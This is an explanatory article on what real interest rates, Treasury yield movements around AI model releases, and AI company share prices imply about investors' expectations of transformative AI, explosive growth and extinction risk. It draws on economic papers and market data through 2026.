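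Chow and colleagues blame the way such studies measure the real rate. Inflation-linked bonds are recent, and the United States has issued them only since 1997. For earlier years, researchers take the ordinary interest rate and subtract an estimate of expected inflation, usually based on past inflation. This estimate can be badly wrong when inflation is changing. In September 2023 American inflation was 3.7% and falling, so a simple estimate of this kind would have been 3.7% for the year ahead, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Old bonds could also default. Paul Schmelzing's long series of real rates rises sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, probably because lenders feared that governments wouldn't repay them.

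Chow and his co-authors use two better measures of the real interest rate. One is the yield on inflation-linked bonds. The other is the ordinary ten-year interest rate minus professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts, available for 89 countries over about 30 years. They subtract default risk from both, estimating it from the price of insurance against default. They then compare these rates with growth forecasts for the same ten years.

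Real rates tended to rise when forecasters expected more growth. Estimates based on changes in the two variables put the rise at 0.2 to 1 point for each extra point of expected growth, with an average of 0.53. These are estimates of γ, and the average is about half the value used in the worked examples. With a γ of 0.53, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% that was certain to happen would add 15 points to the real rate instead of 28, which is still far outside anything in the data.

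The link is positive in every version of the test, but weak. Changes in expected growth explain between 1% and 10% of the changes in real rates, so almost all the movement has other causes. The test also can't show that growth is the cause. The November 2023 draft mentions a further test, marked "in progress", that would use news about patents to isolate changes in expected growth.

A more basic difficulty is that none of these forecasts comes close to a growth explosion. To avoid outliers, the main regressions exclude every case in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The results mostly hold when those cases are included, but applying the estimate to 30% growth still means extrapolating from changes of a few tenths of a point.

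The same difficulty makes the older studies weaker evidence than they look. Over long periods, American growth has seldom changed by more than a percentage point or two. With a γ of about 0.5, this would change real rates by a point at most, and wars, inflation and demographic change could easily hide it. So real rates could rise a great deal in response to 30% growth even if their historical relationship with growth is weak.

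Chow and his co-authors also compare ten-, 15- and 20-year real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with the growth that followed. Higher rates came before faster growth. But they warn that the observations overlap and that the four economies tend to move together. The American data begin in 1999, so they cover little more than one separate 20-year period.

Evidence on extinction risk is even harder to find, because nobody has measured how that risk changed in the past. Researchers have instead studied how people respond to their own risk of death. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. Americans who learned early that they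 carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The 2023 post also cites a few studies from the Cold War in which people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less.

This supports the idea that people save less when they expect a shorter future. These studies might understate how much expecting extinction would reduce saving, because a dying person may still save for her children, and extinction would remove that motive. But the studies concern individuals, so they don't show how much a shared fear would move an economy's interest rate.

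### Rates in 2026

Real rates have risen a good deal since the post appeared. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin said the US 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. The official monthly averages in the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) are slightly lower, at 2.62% for March and 2.66% for April.

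Real yields kept rising over the summer. On 20 August the Treasury sold inflation-linked bonds with 29 and a half years left at a real yield of 2.973%, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). It had sold the same bonds in February at 2.473%. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.04% in May to 2.64% in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

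Suppose that investors gave transformative AI no chance at the end of 2022, when the ten-year and 30-year real yields were both 1.6%, and that nothing else has affected yields since. The 30-year yield at the August auction would then imply about a one in three chance of a growth explosion beginning in 15 years. The ten-year yield in September would imply a 13% chance of one beginning in five years. Much else has happened since 2022, so these figures don't estimate what investors believe. But they show that investors could give transformative AI a substantial chance, though less than even, while real yields remain under 3%.

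Tipswatch, a website for buyers of these bonds, attributes the 2026 rise mostly to the inflation shock from the war in Iran, along with heavier government and corporate borrowing. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, adds that investors now pay less extra for the safety of American government bonds than they used to. If investors value that safety less, the yield has to rise even when expected growth hasn't changed.

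Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, try to separate some of these causes. They study the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail after temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four daily estimates around news about the government's finances, and found that such news explains about a fifth of the rise. They found that news about AI explains none of it. They call the rest a puzzle, and mention possible explanations that include the partial reversal of globalization, the after-effects of post-pandemic inflation, and investment in low-carbon energy. They also cite work by Marco Del Negro and others which found that changing views of the safety of government bonds explain little of the rise, contrary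 to what one might expect from Lustig's argument.

AI may also be raising rates because companies are borrowing to build data centres. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported in June that technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt markets since the start of the year. Goldman Sachs, using a broader count, put AI-related borrowing at $489 billion so far in 2026, compared with $322 billion in all of 2025 (quoted in Pound Sterling Live, 2026). The Dallas Fed (2026) estimated that investors could take on about an eighth as much long-term interest-rate risk from highly rated AI bonds this year as from Treasury bonds.

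This borrowing probably explains only part of the rise in yields. It affects Treasury yields most when investors see the companies' bonds as close substitutes for Treasuries. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that the two have become less alike. Since late 2025, investors have demanded a larger extra yield over Treasuries on many of the companies' bonds.

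Anyone reading interest rates as a forecast has to separate the effect of AI borrowing from the effect of expecting explosive growth. Somebody can lend to Meta for a data centre because she expects to be repaid, without expecting everyone to be 67 times richer. Companies might borrow just as much in an ordinary investment boom. Halperin said on the podcast that AI borrowing was probably already raising rates, but he still concluded that markets were not predicting a growth explosion with strong confidence.

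He also limited the claim to extreme scenarios. Growth of 5% a year would be astounding for the American economy, but he thought it would be hard to detect in interest rates. Under the formula, with a γ of 0.53, ten years of 5% growth instead of 2% would indeed raise the 30-year yield by only about half a point. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, compares the present with the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s, when output per hour grew by 3.6% a year instead of 1.7%. On that basis, he thinks real rates are now lower than they should be if AI is about to bring another lasting boom.

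Federal Reserve officials disagree even on whether AI will raise or lower real rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a governor, who reasons much as Chow and his co-authors do and has modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, expects AI to lower costs and inflation, which would allow the Fed to keep real rates lower for some time. His argument is strongest over the next few years, if companies can produce more before people start to spend their expected gains. It is weaker over 30 years because people have time to spend them.

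### What growth consists of

The formula assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to people once they are rich. The economist Nicholas Decker questions this in a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). Some growth gives people more of the same goods, but some gives them better or entirely new ones. Televisions, for example, are now both cheaper and much better than they used to be. If goods improve while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than today, so people should save more. Rapid progress in AI might therefore come with falling interest rates.

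Suppose AI leads to a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to a person's life and costs $200,000. Anyone who expects this would be foolish to spend her savings now, however rich she expects to become.

Chow and his co-authors accept the point in principle. They cite a model by Philip Trammell in which new goods keep the value of an extra dollar high even as consumption grows without limit, so the growth term drops out of the formula. The term can also drop out if people care only about how much they consume compared with others, because growth that raises everyone's consumption equally then leaves nobody better off. In both cases the extinction term remains, so a low interest rate would still be evidence against a confident expectation of extinction.

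It is unclear how much this matters in practice. When statisticians count a better television as a cheaper one, measured prices rise more slowly and an inflation-linked bond pays out fewer dollars, which removes some of the advantage of holding it. Past growth also brought a steady supply of new goods, so the cross-country estimate of γ should already include their usual effect. Decker's argument works only if AI produces new goods that raise the value of money more than past inventions did. Medicine might do this, but 30% growth would presumably also include much more ordinary production.

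### Who gets the gains

A saver cares about her own future income, which may move differently from GDP. In the formula, if her impatience is 1% and her γ is 1, a saver whose consumption will shrink by 1% a year accepts a real rate of zero, however fast the rest of the economy grows.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, models an economy in which some people live on their wages and can't invest in risky assets. According to his abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduces in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe real rate falls to nearly zero. Under the Ramsey rule, it would rise to 12%. The risk premium on shares grows from 6% to more than 20%. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes his explanation that these people save more in a "desperate bid to preserve purchasing power",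 which pushes the safe rate down.

Chow and his co-authors had anticipated part of this objection in 2023. They replied that interest rates depend mainly on wealthy people, who would expect to gain and would want to borrow, and that growth of 30% a year would be impossible without benefits for the whole economy. The first reply applies to Maresca's model, where shareholders could gain a lot by borrowing from workers at almost no interest and buying more shares, which would push the safe rate back up. His result therefore requires that shareholders can't or won't borrow enough to do this. The second reply is weaker, since GDP can grow quickly while wages fall if the owners of machines receive the difference.

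Ordinary uncertainty also lowers the safe rate, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. If growth varies around its average in a bell curve, the formula without extinction becomes

r = ρ + γg − γ²V/2,

where V is the variance of growth. With a γ of 1 and a standard deviation of two points, the last term is only 0.02 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it is 4.5 points.

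The possibility of a bad outcome from AI can cancel the effect of a good one on interest rates. Suppose investors in the earlier 30-year bond see a 20% chance of explosive growth, which would make the bond's dollar almost worthless to them, and a 20% chance that AI leaves them half as rich as they would otherwise have been. With a γ of 1, the dollar is worth twice as much to them in the second case. In the remaining 60% of cases, nothing unusual happens. The bond is then worth 41 cents and yields 3.0%, the same as it would without AI, even though investors see a 40% chance that AI will greatly change their lives. This only works if people survive the bad outcome, because a risk of extinction raises the rate.

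American households show little sign so far of saving out of fear. The Minneapolis Fed (2026) notes that their saving rate has generally fallen since AI became widely known and is now near historic lows. It finds that households don't seem to be preparing for either a richer or a poorer future. Instead, shareholders have been spending part of their gains from technology shares, which tends to raise interest rates. This is evidence against Maresca's mechanism operating today. But we would also expect this if most people weren't thinking about transformative AI, in which case their saving doesn't reflect a forecast of it.

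Maresca had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). The paper assumes that once AI replaces workers, each household will control a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the model, households therefore race to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. Households accept a low productive return on capital because owning it also secures them a share of future AI income. A loan brings only interest, so it presumably has to pay much more to compete.

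In this model, rates rise well before growth does, so even a one-year rate would be informative. Actual rates are far below 10%, so either investors don't expect such a race or they don't expect it soon. Maresca says that his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", which is wide. The difference between their results comes largely from what people can buy with their savings. Interest rates rise if everybody can buy a claim on AI, because people then compete for capital, but they fall if many people can hold only safe assets and compete for those.

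In another model, from *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero 2026), real rates rise first and fall later. Optimism raises the value of AI capital and the demand for investment, and the real rate goes up while capital owners postpone consumption to pay for that investment. If the optimism lasts long enough, the economy settles in a state with much more capital, higher wages and a lower real rate than before. In Caballero's earlier version of the model, the rate ends up low because capital owners save a larger share of their income as they become richer. A 30-year bond covers both phases, so its yield might hardly change even if the rate for the next five years rose and the rate for the 2040s fell. An observer should therefore look at bonds of several maturities.

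### Whose debt is it?

All these models describe a loan that is certain to be repaid. American government bonds only approximate such a loan, and AI may affect how safe they are. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors Are Long in AI* (2026) that people who hold Treasury bonds are in effect betting on productivity growth, because faster growth brings in more tax and makes the government's debts easier to repay. Good news about AI should therefore make the bonds safer and lower their yields. The three economists offer this as a reason why yields have tended to fall when AI companies release new models. Lustig summarizes the argument in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

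The two effects could easily cancel out. Suppose investors demand an extra 0.8 percentage points on 30-year bonds because they worry about the government's finances. If news then convinces them that there is a 20% chance of explosive growth, the saving motive raises the yield by 0.7 points. If the same news removes most of their worry about the debt, the yield ends up roughly where it began.

This problem should be smaller for inflation-linked bonds than for ordinary ones. A government in trouble can let inflation reduce the value of its ordinary debt, but payments on inflation-linked bonds rise with prices. The government might still not pay in full, so the cross-country study subtracts the cost of insurance against default. Anyone who reads American yields as a forecast of AI could make the same adjustment. But the insurance market is imperfect, and an error of half a percentage point in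 the adjustment could hide most of the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI.

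## How have bond prices moved on news about AI?

Long-term bond yields have tended to fall when AI companies release new models, although the formula for real interest rates implies that they should rise if a release makes investors expect faster growth or fear extinction more. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, last revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi measured the falls and tried to work out what investors had learned.

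An event study compares a price shortly before and after some news, which avoids having to estimate what interest rates would have been without AI. Government debt and the demand for safe bonds also affect yields, but they usually change little between the week before an AI release and the week after. Other news sometimes arrives in the same week, but over many releases it should raise yields about as often as it lowers them.

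Suppose a long-term yield typically moves by 0.06 percentage points a day, in no particular direction. Over 30 trading days, those movements typically add up to a net change of about 0.33 points, enough to hide a fall of 0.1 points after any single release. Averaging over 30 separate releases shrinks the noise to about 0.06 points, and a fall of 0.1 starts to stand out.

The method detects only surprises. If a new model is exactly as good as investors expected, yields shouldn't move, however important the model is.

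### Thirty releases

Andrews and Farboodi used major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four laboratories whose models most often ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. Their list of 30 dates runs from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and 16 of the dates are in 2025.

They measured yields over 15 trading days on either side of each release, and again over 30. These windows are long because news of a model can leak before its release and investors can be slow to react afterwards. Outside testers had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Nvidia's shares fell steeply on 27 January 2025, and commentators blamed a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week earlier.

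Long windows overlap, though. Thirty windows of 61 days come to 1,830 days, and the whole period has only about 800 trading days. Andrews and Farboodi therefore estimated the typical change in yields for each day of the window, using the regression

Δyₜ = Σ α₍ₜ₋τ₎ + εₜ.

Here Δyₜ is the change in the yield on day t, τ is the date of a release, and εₜ is everything else that moved yields that day. The sum covers every release whose window includes day t, so a day three days after one release and eight days before another has an expected change of α₃ + α₋₈. Adding up the α's across the window gives the total effect of a release. This assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects of neighbouring releases add together.

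To find out whether chance could explain the result, they used two tests:

- The permutation test draws 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real list, and counts how often random dates produce an equally extreme change. It assumes that companies might as well have picked their release dates at random within the year.
- The time-shift test keeps the real spacing between releases but slides the yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It allows for one laboratory hurrying out a model because another has just released one. But it needs 199 days of data after the last release, so it leaves out every release after 7 July 2025.

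### How far yields fell

On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields were still lower six weeks after it. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too.

The table gives p-values corrected for the number of maturities tested. A p-value is the chance of a change at least this large if releases had no effect on yields. The last two rows split the releases by what happened to a public forecast of when general AI will arrive.

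| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days each side | Time-shift, 15 days each side | Time-shift, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with the forecast moving earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with the forecast moving later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases, the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Only one of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Trying two windows also makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance, and Andrews and Farboodi note that one can allow for this by doubling the smaller p-value for each test. That gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test.

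Other events could have moved yields in some of these windows. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model. Three more releases fell between 3 November and 6 December 2023, when long-term yields were dropping sharply because investors had begun to expect lower rates from the Federal Reserve. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis leaving out each date, then every possible pair and trio of dates. For the group of 17 releases, they still found a fall in yields every time, but it was no longer statistically significant when certain pairs or trios were left out. For longer maturities, the fall remained significant when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

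A repeated fall in yields is also hard to reconcile with an efficient market. By Samuelson's theorem, investors who know that releases tend to lower yields should buy bonds beforehand, until the expected change at release is about zero. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in the yield raises the price of a ten-year bond that pays no coupons by about 1%, a good return for a few weeks. Companies don't always announce release dates in advance, but traders can often guess them. A prediction market on which week GPT-5 would be released began to move four days before the release.

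The forecast arrival date of general AI moved earlier around only 17 of the 30 releases, close to what coin flips would give. This gives little support to the alternative explanation that investors were repeatedly surprised in the same direction, though that is possible over three years.

### Faster and slower progress

The forecast comes from Metaculus, a prediction website where more than 1,900 people have estimated when the first general AI system will appear. To count, a single system has to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and show general skill at robotics. Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good news about the speed of progress if the median date moved earlier in the 15 trading days on either side of the release, and as bad news if it moved later.

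Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases with good news. This makes coincidence less likely, since there is no obvious reason for Fed policy or bank failures to move with a forecast about AI.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. A better check is whether yields fell most where the forecast date moved earliest, and over the short window they tended to. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched exactly, was 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. Over the long window, the correlations dropped to 0.15 and 0.22, and the corrected p-value rose to 0.44. The extra days add noise, but the drop is large enough to treat the short-window result with caution.

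If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the 13 other releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 releases and 0.5 points around the other 13. But by autumn 2023 that probability was already above 95% and had little room to rise, so these averages come almost entirely from the earliest releases. They can't explain why yields didn't rise around the disappointing releases of 2024 and 2025.

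### Was it the chance of extinction?

Lower yields could mean that investors had become less worried about extinction, or that they saw less chance of a post-scarcity economy, in which people have everything they want and no use for more money. A bond is worthless in either future, so we can't tell from its price which one investors had come to think less likely.

But comparing two kinds of bond can show whether only the chance of extinction has changed. Suppose a $1 payment in 20 years costs 40 cents from an ordinary bond and 60 cents from an inflation-linked one, and investors put the chance of extinction before then at 10%. If they lower it to 5%, both prices rise by a factor of 95/90, to 42.2 and 63.3 cents, so the first is still two-thirds of the second. The probability of extinction cancels out of the ratio because the stochastic discount factor, M, is zero after extinction, whatever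 a bond promises to pay.

The ratio changed around the releases, as ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones at longer maturities. The change was marginally significant at nine years and clearer beyond that. Andrews and Farboodi therefore reject the idea that investors changed their minds only about extinction or post-scarcity. The direction of the change suggests that investors also came to expect lower long-run inflation.

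This doesn't show that the chance of extinction or post-scarcity stayed the same, since it could have changed along with inflation expectations. The test also pools all 30 releases. When Andrews and Farboodi split them, expected inflation fell at all maturities around the 13 slower releases, when yields hardly moved. Around the 17 faster ones, it fell only at longer maturities, so the test is less informative about the releases that matter most.

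### What the fall implies about growth

Andrews and Farboodi measured the size of the change in beliefs using the interest rates that investors can lock in today for loans that begin in ten years. These rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points around an average release. They fell by much the same amount whether the loan lasted one year or ten. If investors had become less sure about long-run growth, the rates on longer loans should have fallen more, because an error in the growth rate compounds with time.

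That leaves growth and extreme outcomes, meaning extinction or post-scarcity. In the formula r = ρ + γg + δ, with a γ of 2, a fall of 0.098 points means that investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points, lowered the annual probability they assign to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of both.

These figures are small for one release but implausible when added up over 30 releases. Together, they lower the annual probability by 2.9 percentage points, so it must have been at least 2.9% to begin with. That means a 59% chance of extinction or post-scarcity within 30 years, and hardly anyone thinks that bond investors believed this in 2022. The changes in annual growth add up to 1.5 percentage points. With the γ of 0.53 from the cross-country data, the total would be 5.5 points, more than the growth rate of the American economy. News between releases could have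 pushed beliefs back up each time, but then the releases alone would be a poor guide to what investors believe.

Andrews and Farboodi have become less sure of what the sign means. In the first version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), they studied releases from 2023 and 2024, including DeepSeek's, and found average falls of more than 0.12 points. They wrote that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism about the direction of these effects". In the 2026 version, they call the model's assumptions implausible and say that the data can't distinguish it from its rivals.

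Those rival explanations connect falling yields with good news about growth: workers who expect to lose out may save more, the rich may save most of their gains, or faster growth may make the government's debt safer. Using the last explanation, Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate in The Two Cents that if productivity grew 0.1 points a year faster, and markets took full account of it, Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 points. They report that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around 17 releases, which on their calculation would take only about 0.013 points of extra growth a year. In another model, a fall of about the same size implies slightly slower growth.

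The price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around AI releases, though it should have fallen if they made the government's debt safer. The extra yield on company bonds over Treasury bonds also didn't widen around the faster releases, as it might have if Treasury bonds had become safer by comparison. Good news about AI may have made companies' debts safer too, which would hide the effect.

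Share prices don't help choose between the models. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much differently around the releases than around random dates. If the releases had brought important news about AI, one would expect at least Nvidia's shares to have reacted.

Andrews and Farboodi use "transformative AI" in their title to mean AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, which is a looser definition than growth of 30% a year. They conclude that investors take this possibility seriously, and a real reaction in Treasury yields would support that. But such a reaction would not show that investors expect explosive growth, because a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in the ordinary growth they expect could produce the same reaction.

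### Open and closed models

The four laboratories in the study mostly keep their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) secret. Other companies publish theirs, so anyone can download and run the models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended the study to 47 releases, 24 of closed models and 23 of open ones from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

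He confirmed that yields fall around closed releases, but found that they rise around open ones. For 30-year Treasury bonds, the fall was between 0.13 and 0.18 points and the rise between 0.11 and 0.15. The evidence for the rise is weaker, and in some of his checks he could hardly tell it from the general trend. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger, with a p-value below 0.01. Inflation-linked bonds showed the same pattern, but the changes were a little over half as large.

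When open and closed releases are combined, the effect on yields is close to zero. This removes the implausible total, because beliefs that fell with one release could recover with the next. But the result is also harder to explain, because open and closed models use much the same technology and the Metaculus forecast moves in similar ways around both. If yields responded to news about what AI can do, they should move in the same direction for both. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead more companies to borrow and invest, or that investors expect the gains to go to different people. He also acknowledges that release dates may coincide with market movements for some unrelated reason.

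He found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which fits poorly with the split in the original study. However, his sample includes many open models. Among closed releases alone, his estimates suggest a larger fall in yields when the date moved earlier, but they are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fell around the releases with good news, but the result was less statistically significant.

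PIMCO, a large manager of bond funds, found a similar pattern in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, which tracks the real interest rate that markets expect for the five years starting five years from now. A copy in Advisor Perspectives (2026) counts 43 AI news days since January 2023, and long-term real yields tended to fall around them. This is not fully independent confirmation, because the AI releases it studied overlap with those in the academic studies. The result is consistent with Christensen and Rudebusch's finding that AI news can't explain the rise in the natural rate since 2020, since news that lowers yields is unlikely to have raised it.

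Model releases in 2026 would be a better test. Researchers chose the laboratories, the windows and the split between open and closed models when they could already see how yields had moved in 2023 and 2024. Those choices are now published, so anyone can apply them unchanged to releases after December 2025.

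## What do AI share prices forecast?

Nvidia's shares hardly reacted to individual model releases, but they rose more than tenfold between the launch of ChatGPT and the end of 2025. Many people take such gains as proof that investors expect AI to transform the economy. But a share is only a claim on one company's profits. If Dₜ is what the company pays its shareholders in year t, and r is the return they require, the price is

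P = E[D₁]/(1 + r) + E[D₂]/(1 + r)² + E[D₃]/(1 + r)³ + …

Economic growth doesn't appear in this formula. To infer growth from a share price, one has to know how much of that growth would reach the company as profit and what return investors would require.

### From output to profit

Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to world output. If five companies sell equally good models, they will undercut each other until prices barely cover costs, and most of the gain will go to their customers. The companies might keep 3% of it, or $300 billion. A company with a secure monopoly could earn the same amount by keeping 30% of a $1 trillion gain. Investors would pay about as much for the five competitors together as for the monopolist, even though the competitors' models add ten times as much to output.

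In their 2023 blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that share prices are a poor guide to when investors expect transformative AI. Their main reason was that AI might cause human extinction, which would make shares worthless. Suppose investors come to believe that a company's future profits will be twice as high if AI goes well, but that there is a 50% chance of everyone dying before the company earns them. The share price would stay the same, so an observer could not tell from it that investors' expectations had changed. But real interest rates would rise.

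Governments might also take the profits. In their later paper, Chow and colleagues think it plausible that a state would nationalize, or try to nationalize, a company that had built transformative AI. Some researchers have proposed that AI companies promise to give away any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI capped what its investors could earn until it reorganized in 2025.

Investors may also be unable to buy shares in the company they expect to succeed. If they expected transformative AI soon, but from a laboratory that isn't publicly traded, an index of listed technology companies might not reflect that expectation. The Ford Motor Company, for example, started in 1903 but didn't sell shares to the public until 1956. An investor who foresaw in 1903 that cars would change the world could have bought shares in many other carmakers, most of which failed.

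### When growth lowers share prices

Even if shareholders keep their full share of the gains, faster growth can make shares cheaper, because it raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. Suppose all companies' dividends grow at the same rate g as the economy, forever. The average share then costs 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend. Putting in the Ramsey rule for the interest rate, r = ρ + γg, and ignoring risk, the price becomes

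1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

times the dividend. With an impatience ρ of 1% and a γ of 1, this is 100, whatever the growth rate. Dividends grow faster, but people value each future dollar less, and the two effects cancel. With a γ of 2, shares cost 33 times dividends when growth is 2% and only 3.2 times when growth is 30%. News that growth was about to jump to 30% would therefore cut share prices by about 90%. With a γ below 1, the same news would raise them.

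Economists disagree about which case is realistic. Many macroeconomists use a γ above 1, while those who study asset prices often use one below 1. Chow and colleagues cite an estimate from mortgage borrowers' choices that amounts to a γ of 10, which would make share prices fall steeply on news of faster growth. (Their draft reverses the general condition, but this example is correct.) Their own estimates from interest rates average 0.53, which would make share prices rise. So whether a booming stock market shows that investors expect explosive growth depends partly on γ.

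This calculation applies to the average share. A company at the centre of an AI boom could increase its profits much faster than the economy grows, and its shares could rise while most others fell. Its share price relative to the rest of the market should therefore be a better guide to AI than the level of the whole market, but we still couldn't use it to work out how large the boom would be.

### Working backwards from $1.4 trillion

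One can at least calculate what profits would justify a given price. Suppose investors value an AI company at $1.4 trillion and require a return of 10% a year. They expect no payments for ten years because the company will spend everything it earns on expansion. From year eleven, it pays out all its profits, which grow by 4% a year.

To earn 10% a year while they wait, shareholders need the company to be worth $1.4 trillion × 1.1¹⁰, or about $3.63 trillion, after ten years. At that point it is an ordinary growing company, worth next year's profit divided by 0.10 − 0.04. Profit in year eleven must therefore be 6% of $3.63 trillion, or about $218 billion.

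The AI company would need a profit of $218 billion in year eleven. Alphabet earned about $132 billion in 2025, and Apple about $112 billion in its financial year. If the AI company kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need sales of about $870 billion, more than any company had in 2025. But if prices rise by 2.5% a year, $218 billion in year eleven will buy what $166 billion buys today, which is about a quarter more than Alphabet's 2025 profit.

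$218 billion is less than 0.2% of world output, which was roughly $117 trillion in 2025. The company could justify its price by becoming somewhat more profitable than Alphabet is now, even if the world otherwise changed little.

The answer depends heavily on the required return, as the table shows.

| Required return | Profit needed in year eleven, if profits then grow 4% a year | Profit needed, if they then grow 6% a year |
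|---|---|---|
| 8% | $121 billion | $60 billion |
| 10% | $218 billion | $145 billion |
| 12% | $348 billion | $261 billion |
| 15% | $623 billion | $510 billion |

These figures are averages over all possible outcomes. If the company has a one in three chance of success and is otherwise worthless, it has to earn about $650 billion when it succeeds, which is only about 0.6% of world output in 2025. It must also earn more if it sells new shares to pay for data centres. If today's shareholders end up with only 70% of the company, the $218 billion becomes $311 billion.

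A valuation would have to be far higher than $1.4 trillion to show that investors expect AI to transform the economy. On the same assumptions, a company that investors expected to earn a tenth of 2025 world output in year eleven would be worth about $75 trillion today, which is comparable to the value of all listed American shares together. No company is worth close to that. Investors may still believe in transformative AI but expect competition or governments to take the profits.

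Companies sometimes encourage a more ambitious interpretation. When SpaceX filed in May 2026 to sell shares to the public, it estimated the total market for its AI-related business at $26.5 trillion. Most of this, $22.7 trillion, is an outside estimate of the size of the entire digital economy. The profit in the example would be less than 1% of a market that size.

### Shares as insurance

The reverse valuation used a required return of 10%, but investors will accept less from a share that pays off when they most need money. Andrew Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, suggests that AI shares do this. If people lose their jobs to AI, the companies that make it will probably be doing well, so a worker who owns shares in them recovers some of her lost income.

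In his model, a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI, has a small chance of happening each year. It raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household 25% poorer. The rest goes to people who own private stakes in AI companies, such as founders, and the household can't buy those stakes. It can buy public AI shares, whose dividends more than triple, while dividends on other shares rise by only 20%.

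With a γ of 4, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to a household after it loses a quarter of its consumption. Households will therefore pay a lot for shares that do well when such a loss happens. The table gives the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

| Chance of a singularity each year | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
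| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a 1% chance a year, AI shares cost twice as much as others relative to dividends, partly because their dividends would grow more. The rest of the difference is what the household pays for insurance. The possibility of extinction makes that insurance less valuable because nobody would be alive to collect on it.

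If this is right, a high price for AI shares partly reflects fear. An optimist who expects large profits and a pessimist who expects to lose her job may both bid up the same share. In the reverse valuation, an investor who accepts an 8% return instead of 10% because the shares provide insurance needs a profit of only $121 billion, so the price implies less about future profits than it seemed to.

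The evidence for this is thin. Chen points out that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. But the Nasdaq contains much besides AI, the S&P 500 contains many of the same companies, and technology companies' earnings have also grown faster. The model's prices are also far below real ones. The S&P 500 traded at about 94 times dividends in May 2026. The people with the most to fear from losing their jobs often own few shares, so it isn't obvious that their fears set the price.

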